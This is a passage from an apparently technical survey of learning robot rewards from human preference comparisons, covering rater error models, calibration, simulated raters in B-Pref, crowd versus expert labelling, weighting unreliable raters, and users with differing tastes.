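When a study collects labels during training, the robot improves while the raters gain experience and get tired, so a change in the labels could come from either. Researchers could separate the two by repeating some pairs of clips from the first round in every later round. Because those clips stay the same, any change in the answers comes from the raters. The time between showings also helps to distinguish random slips from drift. A rater who repeats 82% of answers after one minute and 82% after two hours is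 probably making random slips at a steady rate. If the second figure falls to 70%, the rater has either become less careful or adopted a new standard. Changes that mostly go in one direction, such as a growing preference for faster robots, would suggest a new standard.

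## What rater errors do to the learned reward

Measures of rater agreement estimate how many labels are wrong, but the same error rate can do almost no harm on one task and ruin the policy on another. The damage depends on which pairs are mislabelled and on what the fitting procedure assumes about the rater.

### How sharply choices follow return

The general form of the Bradley-Terry formula contains a number that this account has so far left out, the rationality coefficient β:

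P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

"Rationality" here means only how closely choices follow return. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. If clip A's return is higher by 1, a rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time and a rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that earlier work often omits β, as the 2017 experiments did, and that this amounts to setting it to 1.

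A wrong β often does no harm, because comparisons determine only the product of β and the return. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a flexible reward model can compensate for a wrong β by scaling its rewards. Knox and colleagues rely on this when they fit the formula to simulated raters who never err, since large enough rewards bring the predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1. A wrong β causes trouble when something else fixes the scale of the reward, or when the raters' actual β varies between pairs.

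### Random flips

Suppose a rater follows the formula with β = 1 but presses the wrong key with probability e, whatever the clips show. A vote for A is then either a correctly entered preference for A or a wrongly entered preference for B:

P_obs = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

As long as e is below one half, P_obs is above 0.5 whenever P is, so enough labels will still put the two clips in the right order. The size of the difference does not survive. A fitting procedure that ignores the flips settles on a difference of ln(P_obs / (1 − P_obs)). The table shows the result for e = 0.1, along with the result under the 2017 allowance for random answers:

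| True difference | Better clip chosen, no flips | Better clip chosen, 10% flips | Fitted difference, flips ignored | Fitted difference, 2017 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Rater errors shrink small differences in reward between clips by about a fifth. They cap large differences at ln 9, or about 2.2, because raters never choose the better clip more than 90% of the time. A difference that was three times as large as another can end up only about one and a half times as large.

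Christiano and colleagues allowed for 5% wrong answers because people can make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This changes a predicted probability P to 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

The allowance for rater error mainly limits the effect of a wrong label on an obvious pair. Suppose the reward model scores A 6 points above B and the rater picks B. Under the plain formula, the label adds 6.0 to the loss, and the gradient on the score difference has a size of nearly 1, the maximum. With the allowance, the label adds 3.0 and the gradient shrinks to 0.04, so the reward model can keep the large difference. But when the reward model is confident and wrong, a correct label also barely changes its prediction.

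The allowance is set for raters who flip 5% of their answers, so it only partly corrects for raters who flip 10%. It can also overcorrect. A rater who flips 1% of answers picks the better clip 98.8% of the time when the clips' rewards differ by 6. The capped prediction can't reach that figure at any finite difference, so the fitted difference keeps growing until something else, such as a penalty on large network weights, stops it.

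### When the best policy changes

If the learned reward is the only objective, multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policy is best. The scale matters if the designer adds a penalty by hand. Suppose a smoother movement is worth 2 more to the rater but requires extra torque that the designer penalises by 1.5, so the movement is worth making. If 10% of the rater's labels are flipped, the movement adds only 1.4 to the learned reward, and the robot avoids it.

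Flips can also change which policy is best under the learned reward without any added penalty, because they shrink large differences more than small ones. For example, a walking robot can climb down from a ledge or jump. The reward for a successful jump is 2 higher than for climbing, and the reward for a fall is 6 lower, so jumping is better only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If raters compare each outcome with climbing and flip 10% of their answers, the learned differences shrink to 1.4 and 2.2, and jumping appears better once its success rate exceeds 61%. A robot that lands 70% of its jumps will therefore jump when it should climb, even though the learned reward puts all three outcomes in the right order. Collecting more labels would not correct the threshold. Random errors average out when estimating which clip is better, but they bias estimates of how much better it is unless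 the fitting procedure allows for the right error rate.

### Systematic error

Suppose raters make no slips but overvalue speed. A careful clip has a true return of 2 and a fast one a true return of 1, but raters overrate the fast clip by 1.5, as if its return were 2.5. They then choose the fast clip 62% of the time, instead of 27% without the bias.

The fitted advantage of the fast clip is 0.5, but its true advantage is −1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 after 100 labels and from 0.37 to 0.63 after 1,000. More labels make the estimate more precise but do not move it towards the true value. Nobody could detect the bias from the labels alone, because raters who truly valued speed that much would make the same choices.

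A bias of 1.5 reverses the raters' usual preference only when the true difference between two clips is less than 1.5. If the careful clip were better by 3, raters would still choose it 82% of the time. The bias may therefore do little visible harm early in training, when some clips show a robot walking and others show it flailing on the floor. As the policy improves, its clips become more alike in quality, and the bias determines the outcome of more comparisons. The policy can then keep becoming faster and less careful as long as each step adds more undeserved reward than it loses in true return.

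### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. Of all the pairs for which it predicts an 80% preference, raters should prefer the predicted clip in about 80%. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|

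The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports both measures for reward models on control tasks and plots predictions against outcomes in ten bins. Of the five methods it compares, PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC had the lowest calibration error, so how a reward model is fitted affects calibration even on the same task.

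Calibration matters because the reward model's scores become the policy's objective. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that, for language models, a given rise in a well-calibrated score should mean that people prefer the new outputs at a predictable rate. This holds only for outputs similar to the training data and scores in the range that the researchers checked. A robot policy may leave that range as it learns new behaviour.

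Calibration also measures only how well a reward model predicts raters' choices, not whether those choices are right, so a good calibration score cannot rule out either kind of rater error. In the speed example, a reward model that predicts 62% for the fast clip is perfectly calibrated but ranks the clips the wrong way round. With 10% of choices flipped, a reward model that predicts 80% for the better clip is perfectly calibrated even though an error-free rater would choose that clip 88% of the time.

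Poor calibration often comes from assuming the same β for every pair. Suppose the true penalty is 1 for knocking over a can and 2 for denting it. Raters notice every knock but few dents, so β is 4 for pairs that differ in a knock and 0.5 for pairs that differ in a dent. They choose the clip without the knock 98% of the time and the clip without the dent 73% of the time. A reward model fitted with β = 1 for every pair sets the penalty at 4 for a knock and 1 for a dent. It predicts both frequencies and ranks both pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it will dent three cans to avoid knocking over one.

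*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models such errors in a general way, with the chance of a wrong label depending on what the clips contain. That chance may depend on the average size of certain features of the robot's states or actions over a clip, or it may rise as the two clips' returns get closer. The Bradley-Terry formula already assigns a higher chance of error to close pairs. Errors tied to a feature are more harmful because they change how much that feature counts in the learned reward.

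Differences in sharpness between raters are less harmful if all raters see similar pairs. If two clips differ in reward by 2, a rater with β = 2 chooses the better one 98% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.2 chooses it 60% of the time. Pooling their choices equally gives 79%, which leads to a fitted difference of 1.3 instead of 2. This compresses the reward scale, much as random flips do.

Interfaces that force raters to choose between equally good clips cause a related problem. If raters split evenly, the fitted reward difference approaches zero, but more slowly than if they could report a tie. If they pick the faster robot 60% of the time, the reward model learns a speed bonus of 0.4. A synthetic rater that never reports ties and always picks the better clip causes a larger distortion, because the fit to its answers keeps improving as the fitted difference grows, whether the true difference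 is 0.01 or 10.

### Simulated raters in B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of synthetic raters to measure the effect of different errors on training. Earlier tests had mostly used perfect synthetic raters, and testing every algorithm on people would have been too slow. Each simulated rater judges a pair in the same sequence:

1. If both returns are below a threshold δ_skip, it discards the pair.
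2. If the returns differ by less than δ_equal, it reports a tie.
3. Otherwise it chooses a clip by the logistic formula with coefficient β, using a return that gives more weight to later steps.
4. With probability ε, it reports the opposite of its choice.

For a clip of H steps, the weighted return is:

R_γ(A) = Σ γ^(H − t) · r(t), summed over the time steps t = 1 to H

With γ = 1, every step counts equally. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip, the length used for the walking tasks, carry about 65% of the weight. Each imperfect rater differs from the perfect one in a single setting. Each of the two thresholds is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over the length of a clip, so both rise as the robot improves.

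Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms and found that both often did badly when raters gave wrong labels. One was an updated version of the 2017 method. The other, PEBBLE, lets the robot explore varied behaviour before the first question and rescores all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. The tests used a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole.

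Lee and colleagues show their results as graphs, but a later paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reports numbers for the same kinds of raters. The last column below averages 13 of its PEBBLE results. As in the walker study, a policy trained on the benchmark reward scores 1.

| Simulated rater | Setting in B-Pref | Average score |
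|---|---|---|
| Perfect | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | 0.62 |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | 0.55 |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | 0.44 |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Skipping | δ_skip above 0 | 0.65 |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | 0.70 |

The mistaken rater led to a lower score than the perfect rater in all 13 results. The size of the drop depends heavily on the task. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), the mistaken rater lowered PEBBLE's score from 0.87 to 0.82 when a simulated cheetah learned to run, but from 0.94 to 0.55 in another experiment with 2,000 labels. Scores also vary by around 0.2 within each condition, so small differences between raters on a single task mean little.

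Random flips leave the order of each pair intact when each pair has many labels, but these raters judge each pair only once, which may explain the average loss of nearly a third. About 200 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, and there are no repeated answers to correct them. A neural network can fit a wrong label by assigning reward to an irrelevant feature that happened to appear in the chosen clip. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls features that have no effect on the true reward nuisance variables. The policy may then learn to produce them.

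The mistaken rater is also as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a close one, whereas the stochastic rater errs mainly on close pairs, where a wrong answer matters less. This may explain why the stochastic rater did less damage, but the comparison is hard to interpret because that rater's error rate differs between tasks. Lee and colleagues adjusted the thresholds for skips and ties to each task's reward scale but left β at 1, and multiplying a task's benchmark reward by ten has the same effect on this rater as multiplying β by ten.

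The equal rater scored higher than the perfect one in 12 of the 13 results. The two differ only in whether they call ties, so other human traits cannot account for the gain. Lee and colleagues also found that ties and skipped pairs helped more than perfect labels on hard tasks such as the four-legged walker. These findings support Metcalf and colleagues' suggestion that ties explain the good early results of human labels in the walker study.

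B-Pref provides much less evidence about systematic error. Only the short-sighted rater has a consistent bias in what it values, and its effect was small. In a steady gait, the end of a clip looks much like the rest, so a rater who mostly watches the end will usually reach the same verdict as one who watches the whole clip. None of the raters misjudges depth or favours speed.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels, which replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05. It brought only marginal gains with the mistaken rater. They describe it as following the 2017 work, but the two methods change the fitted reward difference in opposite directions. The 2017 allowance caps the reward model's prediction, so the fitted difference can be larger than the raw choice frequencies alone would give. Smoothing moves the labels towards a tie, which shrinks the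 difference further. For the pair with a true difference of 6 and 10% flips, smoothing lowers the fitted difference from 2.2 to 1.8, whereas the allowance raises it to 2.8. The marginal gains from smoothing are therefore not evidence against the 2017 allowance.

### Assuming the wrong kind of rater

Allowing for errors requires a model of the rater, and every such model will be somewhat wrong. Researchers have studied the effects of these inaccuracies most thoroughly for demonstrations, where a person performs the task and an algorithm infers the reward from their actions. The algorithm usually assumes that the person is noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often, with β again setting how much more often. In principle, the lessons also apply to comparisons, although the numerical results don't carry over.

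Ghosal and colleagues studied β for both kinds of feedback in small grid worlds and found that assuming too low a value is safer than assuming too high a value. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks a clip whose return is lower by 2. Under the true reward, that answer has a probability of 27% if the algorithm assumes β = 0.5, 12% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 3. With a high assumed β, one mistake is almost enough to rule out the true reward. If the rater never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low value only makes the algorithm less certain. The assumed β matters here because the candidate rewards have a fixed scale, so the algorithm cannot rescale them to compensate for a wrong β.

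Researchers estimated β by giving people known rewards and asking them to answer accordingly. In a study with seven people, using this estimate improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations, which people gave through deliberately slippery controls. It made no difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Fitting β treats a demonstrator's bias as noise. In simulations, this helped with short-sighted demonstrators but not with those who were too optimistic about chance events.

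*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a nearly correct model of the person does not, in general, guarantee a nearly correct reward. The paper proves that for any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

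The proof constructs this person artificially. In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours numbers near 0 or near 1 depending on a hidden parameter θ. The algorithm is given a single choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But this person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, and does so only when θ is close to 0. The interval is so narrow that the person's behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions overall, but it contains the only choice the algorithm was given.

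Real people are unlikely to have biases that match a dataset so exactly. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the logarithm of each action's probability be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with a single peak and at least a minimum curvature c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become attractive again as it rises further. The expected error is then bounded:

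average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

Here θ* are the parameters inferred with the true model of the person, and θ̃ are those inferred with the assumed model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is averaged here over the situations the person encounters. If the condition holds, halving the error in the model halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

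For comparisons, the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is concave if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, although a single pair cannot provide curvature in every direction. Concavity is not guaranteed if the reward is a neural network. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task in which sensible behaviour violates the concavity condition, because moving up is best for low and high values of a parameter but not for values in between.

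Their experiments agree with the optimistic result. They collected demonstrations of the Lunar Lander game from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people and treated it as the true human behaviour. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as they moved the assumed human model from near-perfect play towards this network. But the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The bound also covers only the error in the reward, and even a small error can have large effects on the resulting policy in a new environment.

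### Errors that carry information

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested larger mismatches by simulating demonstrators with about eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. Treating these demonstrators as noisily rational sometimes gave worse estimates of the reward than ignoring their behaviour. In one grid world, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward without considering a bigger one further away. An algorithm that assumes foresight infers that the nearby reward must be almost as large as the distant one. This is consistent with the bound, which allows a large error in the reward when the model of the person is far off.

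Their more surprising finding is that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one, provided the algorithm knows the bias. In a simulated driving task, a car merged into traffic under one of four possible rewards, which gave different weight to speed. The driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead:

| Planning horizon | Information gained about the reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 |
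| 5 steps | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 |

Full knowledge of the reward would correspond to ln 4, or 1.386 nats. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. The short-sighted drivers drove worse but revealed more about their preferences, because they left the road to overtake when they valued speed enough and merged normally otherwise.

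The same holds for comparisons. As in the earlier gamble example, a rater who makes fewer errors as the difference in return grows reveals more than one who never errs. Random flips add no such information because they are equally common at every difference.

Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model of the bias is often enough. An algorithm given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. These results come from simulated people whose biases the researchers chose. In the speed example, a researcher who knows that raters overcredit the fast clip by 1.5 can subtract that amount to recover its true advantage of −1. Subtracting only 1 gives −0.5, which still ranks the clips correctly.

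With real raters, researchers first have to discover the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated whether an algorithm could learn people's biases from their demonstrations instead of having researchers specify them. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper's conclusion was that this is difficult without prior knowledge. The speed example illustrates the difficulty, because a taste for speed and a tendency to overrate it produce the same labels. Researchers can separate the two by using known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did to estimate β. If raters know exactly what each outcome is worth and still choose the fast clip too often, the excess measures their bias, at least on that task.

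## Rater expertise, differing tastes and combining several raters

Researchers can look for raters who don't have a particular bias, instead of correcting for it afterwards. Three kinds of expertise could help. People who know the task can recognise a good result, people who know robots can tell a risky movement from a harmless one, and experienced labellers notice small differences and judge consistently across many comparisons. A rater may not have all three. For example, a nurse may know how a feeding robot should move without knowing what its motors can do.

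### Crowd workers and experts

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed comparison of crowd workers with experts. The researchers paid about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked on robots or reinforcement learning, to compare clips from 30 simulated tasks. The workers received written rules for each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, the researchers also asked them to play for at least ten minutes. The researchers mixed in some clips they had already judged themselves, and discarded labels when accuracy on these clips was too low.

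To test this procedure, experts labelled 300 clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. The researchers then collected crowd labels with the written rules alone, with the worked examples added, and with the filter added too. Each addition raised the crowd's agreement with the experts, which reached 98% with all three in place.

This shows that people without robotics training can learn to apply an expert's standard, but the task made this easy. The rules put reaching the finish and avoiding a crash first, then average speed, and let workers call a tie if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter also raised the figure directly, because it removed labels from people who disagreed with the experts. If the experts had misjudged some type of clip, the filter would have favoured workers who made the same mistake.

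Yuan and colleagues did not train policies on expert labels, so their results can't show how much performance a crowd costs. They compared policies trained on crowd labels with policies trained on synthetic labels and on the benchmark reward. The table gives the averages for the steadiest of their three learning algorithms, with the standard reward model for the robot tasks:

| Tasks | Benchmark reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
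|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running robots | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving, success rate (%) | 70 | 63 | 71 |

The crowd did about as well as the synthetic rater. Nearly all of the gap for the robot hand comes from one of nine datasets, where scores varied greatly across three runs. But all these policies learned from fixed recordings, which can make up for a poor reward and may have done so in the pen task.

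In Yuan and colleagues' study of five Atari games, agents trained on crowd workers' labels played slightly or much better than agents trained on synthetic labels. In Breakout, they scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with synthetic ones. In the 2018 Atari study, contractors had done clearly worse than a synthetic rater on Breakout and Pong. Playing for ten minutes may have helped Yuan and colleagues' workers, but those workers also received different instructions from the contractors, and their agents did not learn by playing the game, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the ten minutes of play helped.

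Yuan and colleagues' instructions for the walking robot mentioned "minimizing energy costs", which a video doesn't show, but the detailed rules covered only gait and distance. An experienced engineer might guess energy use from the movement, but most crowd workers could not.

Judging some tasks takes knowledge that is hard to fit into a page of rules. In the BASALT competitions, agents had to complete loosely defined tasks in the game Minecraft, such as building a house. Judges compared videos of the results, and the organisers required them to have experience of the game. This seems sensible, since a newcomer might mistake a normal step in building for aimless digging, but the requirement doesn't show how much worse newcomers would have judged.

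### What a majority vote can correct

If experts are scarce, researchers can ask several less reliable people about each pair and take the majority answer. Suppose five raters each pick the better clip 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

A majority vote of five raters is therefore right 68% of the time. Eleven raters would reach 75% and 25 would reach 85%. If all the raters get the same pairs wrong, the majority is right 60% of the time, however many vote.

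Real errors probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the camera misleads everyone on a fifth of the pairs, and on the rest each rater is independently right 75% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, and a majority vote of five is right 72% of the time. Adding more raters can never raise this above 80%, because everyone is wrong on the misleading pairs.

A majority vote also uses labels that could have covered other pairs. If raters are right 60% of the time, a majority label from five of them carries about 0.10 bits of information about which clip is better, while five single labels on different pairs carry about 0.15 bits in total. The vote loses some information because it treats a 3–2 split like a 5–0 one. Single labels are riskier if the reward model fits individual mistakes, as it seemed to do with B-Pref's mistaken rater. Repeated labels also show which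 raters to trust.

### Finding the reliable raters without an answer key

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight. If rater A is right 90% of the time, B 70% and C 60%, the majority of the three is right 83% of the time, which is worse than A alone. A researcher who knew these accuracies would follow A.

Surprisingly, the accuracies can be worked out without knowing a single right answer. If raters err independently and equally often on every pair, the rate at which A and B agree depends only on their accuracies p:

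2 × agreement − 1 = (2p(A) − 1) × (2p(B) − 1)

In this example, A and B agree on 66% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. The left-hand side is 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08 respectively. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2p(A) − 1)² = 0.64, so p(A) is 0.9. The data would fit equally well if p(A) were 0.1 and every other rater's accuracy p were replaced by 1 − p, so the researcher has to assume most raters do better than chance.

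The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. It gives each rater a table of error rates, which can show, for example, that someone often calls a tie when the left clip is better. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Treat the current best answers, at first the majority's, as correct and estimate each rater's error rates from them.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for every question, so that reliable raters count for more.

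The steps repeat until the results stop changing. Dawid and Skene tested their method on doctors' assessments of patients, not on judgements of robots. The method assumes that every question has a right answer and that, given that answer, raters make errors independently of one another.

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied a related method to simulated robots. It collects every rater's answers to the same pairs, coded as +1 or −1, and computes how strongly the raters' answers vary together. The main pattern in this table of covariances (its leading eigenvector) gives each rater a weight v, and the label for a pair is the sign of the weighted vote:

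label = sign( Σ v(i) × answer(i), summed over raters i )

All the raters were programs, whose error settings Chhan and colleagues drew at random from the kinds used in B-Pref. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, a range chosen to resemble the 12% to 37% found in an earlier study of people. Across 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, the weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of cases, usually by up to four percentage points. The gain was larger when the raters' reliability varied more, as one would expect, because a majority vote already gives equally reliable raters the right weights.

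For a crowd of 15 where the weighted labels were about four points more accurate, policies trained on them also earned more reward on all three tasks. The policies differed less for a crowd where the two methods were about equally accurate. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small gains in accuracy build up over repeated rounds of training.

The method needs every rater to answer every question, so 15 raters must provide 15 times as many labels as one. The experiments did not test whether the same number of labels would have been more useful if spread over 15 times as many pairs, with one rater per pair. The method also assumes that a majority of raters share a goal and that raters err independently. The simulated raters had no shared illusion that could make their errors strongly correlated.

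Human raters might make the same mistakes. In the three-rater example, suppose a camera angle often misleads both B and C on the same pairs, so that they agree on 74% of pairs instead of 54%, although each is as accurate as before. The calculation now gives estimated accuracies of 66% for A, 99% for B and 74% for C. A vote weighted by 2p − 1 would always follow B and be right 70% of the time, whereas a plain majority would be right 75% of the time. Reliability models can therefore increase the effect of shared errors, because they treat agreement as evidence of skill.

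### Choosing whom to ask

A rater may be reliable on some clips and not on others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, represent this by letting the rationality coefficient β depend on the pair of clips being compared. Each of their four synthetic raters has a β near 1 in a region of behaviour and chooses more randomly outside it.

They trained policies with PEBBLE, one of the algorithms tested in B-Pref, and either picked a rater at random for each pair or picked the one with the highest β. The table shows the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation:

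| Choice of rater | Balancing a pole on a cart | Two-legged walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the pair | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The improvement in walking is large and clear. The pole results varied so much that five runs are weak evidence. Both figures measure the benefit of knowing the raters perfectly, because the algorithm could look up each rater's β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that such a lookup would not be feasible with real people, and that they found it difficult to estimate expertise in their early attempts.

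Some pairs fall outside every rater's expertise. One rater might know how a robot should grasp and another how it should drive, but neither may be able to compare a good grasp with a good drive. Daniels-Koch and Freedman reduced the number of such pairs by pairing similar clips. This method alone lowered the pole-balancing score to 580, possibly because comparing near-identical clips gives the reward model little information. When they also favoured pairs for which copies of the reward model gave different predictions, the scores were 794 for pole balancing and 939 for walking.

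A less reliable rater can sometimes be the better one to ask, even when everyone's reliability is known. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one label gives an average of β² · P · (1 − P) information about the size of a difference in return, where β is the rater's reliability and P is the probability of choosing the better clip. For a difference of 2, a rater with β = 1 provides nearly five times as much information as one with β = 3, who almost always gives the same answer. For a difference of 0.5, the rater with β = 3 provides almost six times as much as the other. A good system would therefore send close pairs to the more reliable rater and some of the clearer pairs to the less reliable one.

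*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) chooses questions at random and, for each one, picks the rater whose answer should improve the reward model most. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) also accounts for the cost of asking, since an expert's hour may cost more than a crowd worker's, and estimates each rater's reliability (β). Its case study concerns vaccine testing, not people watching robots. Both methods assume that raters share one reward and differ only in how reliably they follow it, so neither would correctly model a careful rater who wants something else.

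### When raters want different behaviour

Experts can settle questions such as whether a grasp will hold, but not how fast a wheelchair should carry someone, because that person has to ride at the chosen speed. If users disagree about the speed, combining their labels into one reward may produce a compromise that none of them wants.

Suppose half the users like a speed of 0.5 metres per second and half like 1.5, and each user's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. For a speed v, the average reward is:

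½ · [ −(v − 0.5)² ] + ½ · [ −(v − 1.5)² ] = −(v − 1)² − 0.25

The best speed on average is 1 metre per second, but it suits nobody if people accept only speeds within 0.3 metres per second of their ideal. Pooled comparisons also favour this compromise. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, they prefer 1 metre per second to either group's ideal in 56% of comparisons.

If users never made mistakes, they would split evenly on every comparison between two speeds from 0.5 to 1.5, because one group would always choose the slower speed and the other the faster. The reward model would therefore assign all these speeds the same reward, even though every user has a firm preference. If the groups were 70% and 30% of users instead, the larger group would win every comparison and the robot would move at the speed that group prefers.

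One reward per user would avoid this, but each person may give too few labels to train one. A manufacturer may also have to validate every policy it sells. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, point to powered exoskeletons, which US regulators treat as medical devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC, learns a small number of representative rewards, which the manufacturer sets in advance. Users label single clips as good or bad, and training then proceeds as follows:

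1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, using everyone's clips but none of their labels. This gives all the reward models a common description of the robot's behaviour.
2. The system assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's labels.
3. It retrains each reward model on its own users' labels, and gives everyone else's labels a weight of 0.05 so that a small group doesn't leave its model with almost no data.
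4. After eight rounds of steps 2 and 3, it trains one policy for each reward model.

This resembles Dawid and Skene's procedure, but the hidden variable is the group a person belongs to instead of the right answer to a question.

Kim, Lee and colleagues used 30 scripted users to test PREC on four simulated robots that walk, hop or run. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, regular gait and low energy use, and labelled 50 or 100 clips. The researchers scored each policy from 0 to 1 by its own users' criteria. They looked at the average user, the worst-off 30% and the geometric mean, which falls when scores are unequal.

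With three or five rewards and no added label errors, PREC beat every comparison method on all three measures for every robot. These methods included a single pooled reward, which had to fit contradictory labels, and a separate reward for each user, which had too little data. The result mostly held when the researchers used B-Pref's error types to alter 16% or 28% of the labels.

Representative rewards still serve some people poorly. On the four-legged robot, PREC scored 0.47 for all users but only 0.17 for the worst-off 30%, averaged over versions with two, three and five rewards. More labels per person might also favour individual rewards, because their main weakness here was a lack of data.

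The scripted users were probably easier to group than real people would be. Every user called a clip good if it scored above 0.5, so none was stricter than the others. The method might group two strict people together because both label most clips bad, even if one cares about stability and the other about speed. Asking raters to compare clips would reduce this problem, because even a strict rater has to choose one of the two.

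### Telling taste from error

A group of raters who consistently disagree with the rest may want something different, or they may all have misread the clips. PREC would give the group its own reward in either case. Chhan and colleagues also looked for minority views, using a simulated hopping robot that eleven raters judged by forward speed and four by height. Early in training, the four who judged by height had weights below zero because their answers tended to oppose the majority's. A rater who guesses at random would have a weight near zero, so the method could distinguish the minority from random guessers in this case.

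Later in training, the two groups became indistinguishable. Clips with faster hops also had higher ones, so both groups chose the same clips, although their goals hadn't changed. In a larger trial with groups of 110 and 40 raters, an automatic grouping method found two groups early on and only one later. Failing to find a minority therefore doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing. To reveal a difference in taste, researchers have to show raters pairs that force a choice, such as a fast low hop against a slow high one.

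Such pairs still can't distinguish a taste from a shared illusion, but follow-up questions could:

| Follow-up | Careless rater | Rater misled by the camera | Rater with a different taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again | Answer often changes | Same answer | Same answer |
| Ask a factual question, such as which robot moved faster | Occasional mistakes | Wrong on the misleading clips | Right |
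| Add the missing camera view or measurement | Answer often changes | Changes in a consistent direction | Same answer |

The factual questions need answers that a simulator or sensor can check. Yuan and colleagues came close to this when they had workers compare clips of a two-legged walker separately on speed, stride, preferred leg, torso height and resemblance to a human. A simulator can check the speed and height answers, so a researcher could see which raters had misread the clips before asking which walk they preferred. Yuan and colleagues instead used the labels to train a policy whose speed and torso height a user could adjust while it ran. This avoids averaging tastes, since raters only describe the behaviour and each user decides how much of each quality they want.

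The third follow-up tests for an illusion most directly, but a changed answer needs careful interpretation. Someone who sees a force measurement for the first time may discover that they care about force, so the change may reflect their taste as well as what they learned about the clip. All of these tests also require a record of who gave each label, which Chhan and colleagues note is typically missing from public collections of people's diverse preferences.

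## Choosing the clips, the question and the interface

Even a reliable rater gives a nearly random label when two clips look the same. Label quality also depends on which clips the system shows, how long they are, which answers it accepts and what else is on the screen.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Raters' time is limited, so many systems select pairs of clips whose labels should give the reward model new information. Christiano and colleagues trained three copies of the reward model on different random samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed raters those on which the copies' predictions varied most. If all the copies already predict that people will prefer walking to falling, another label on that comparison will probably add little.

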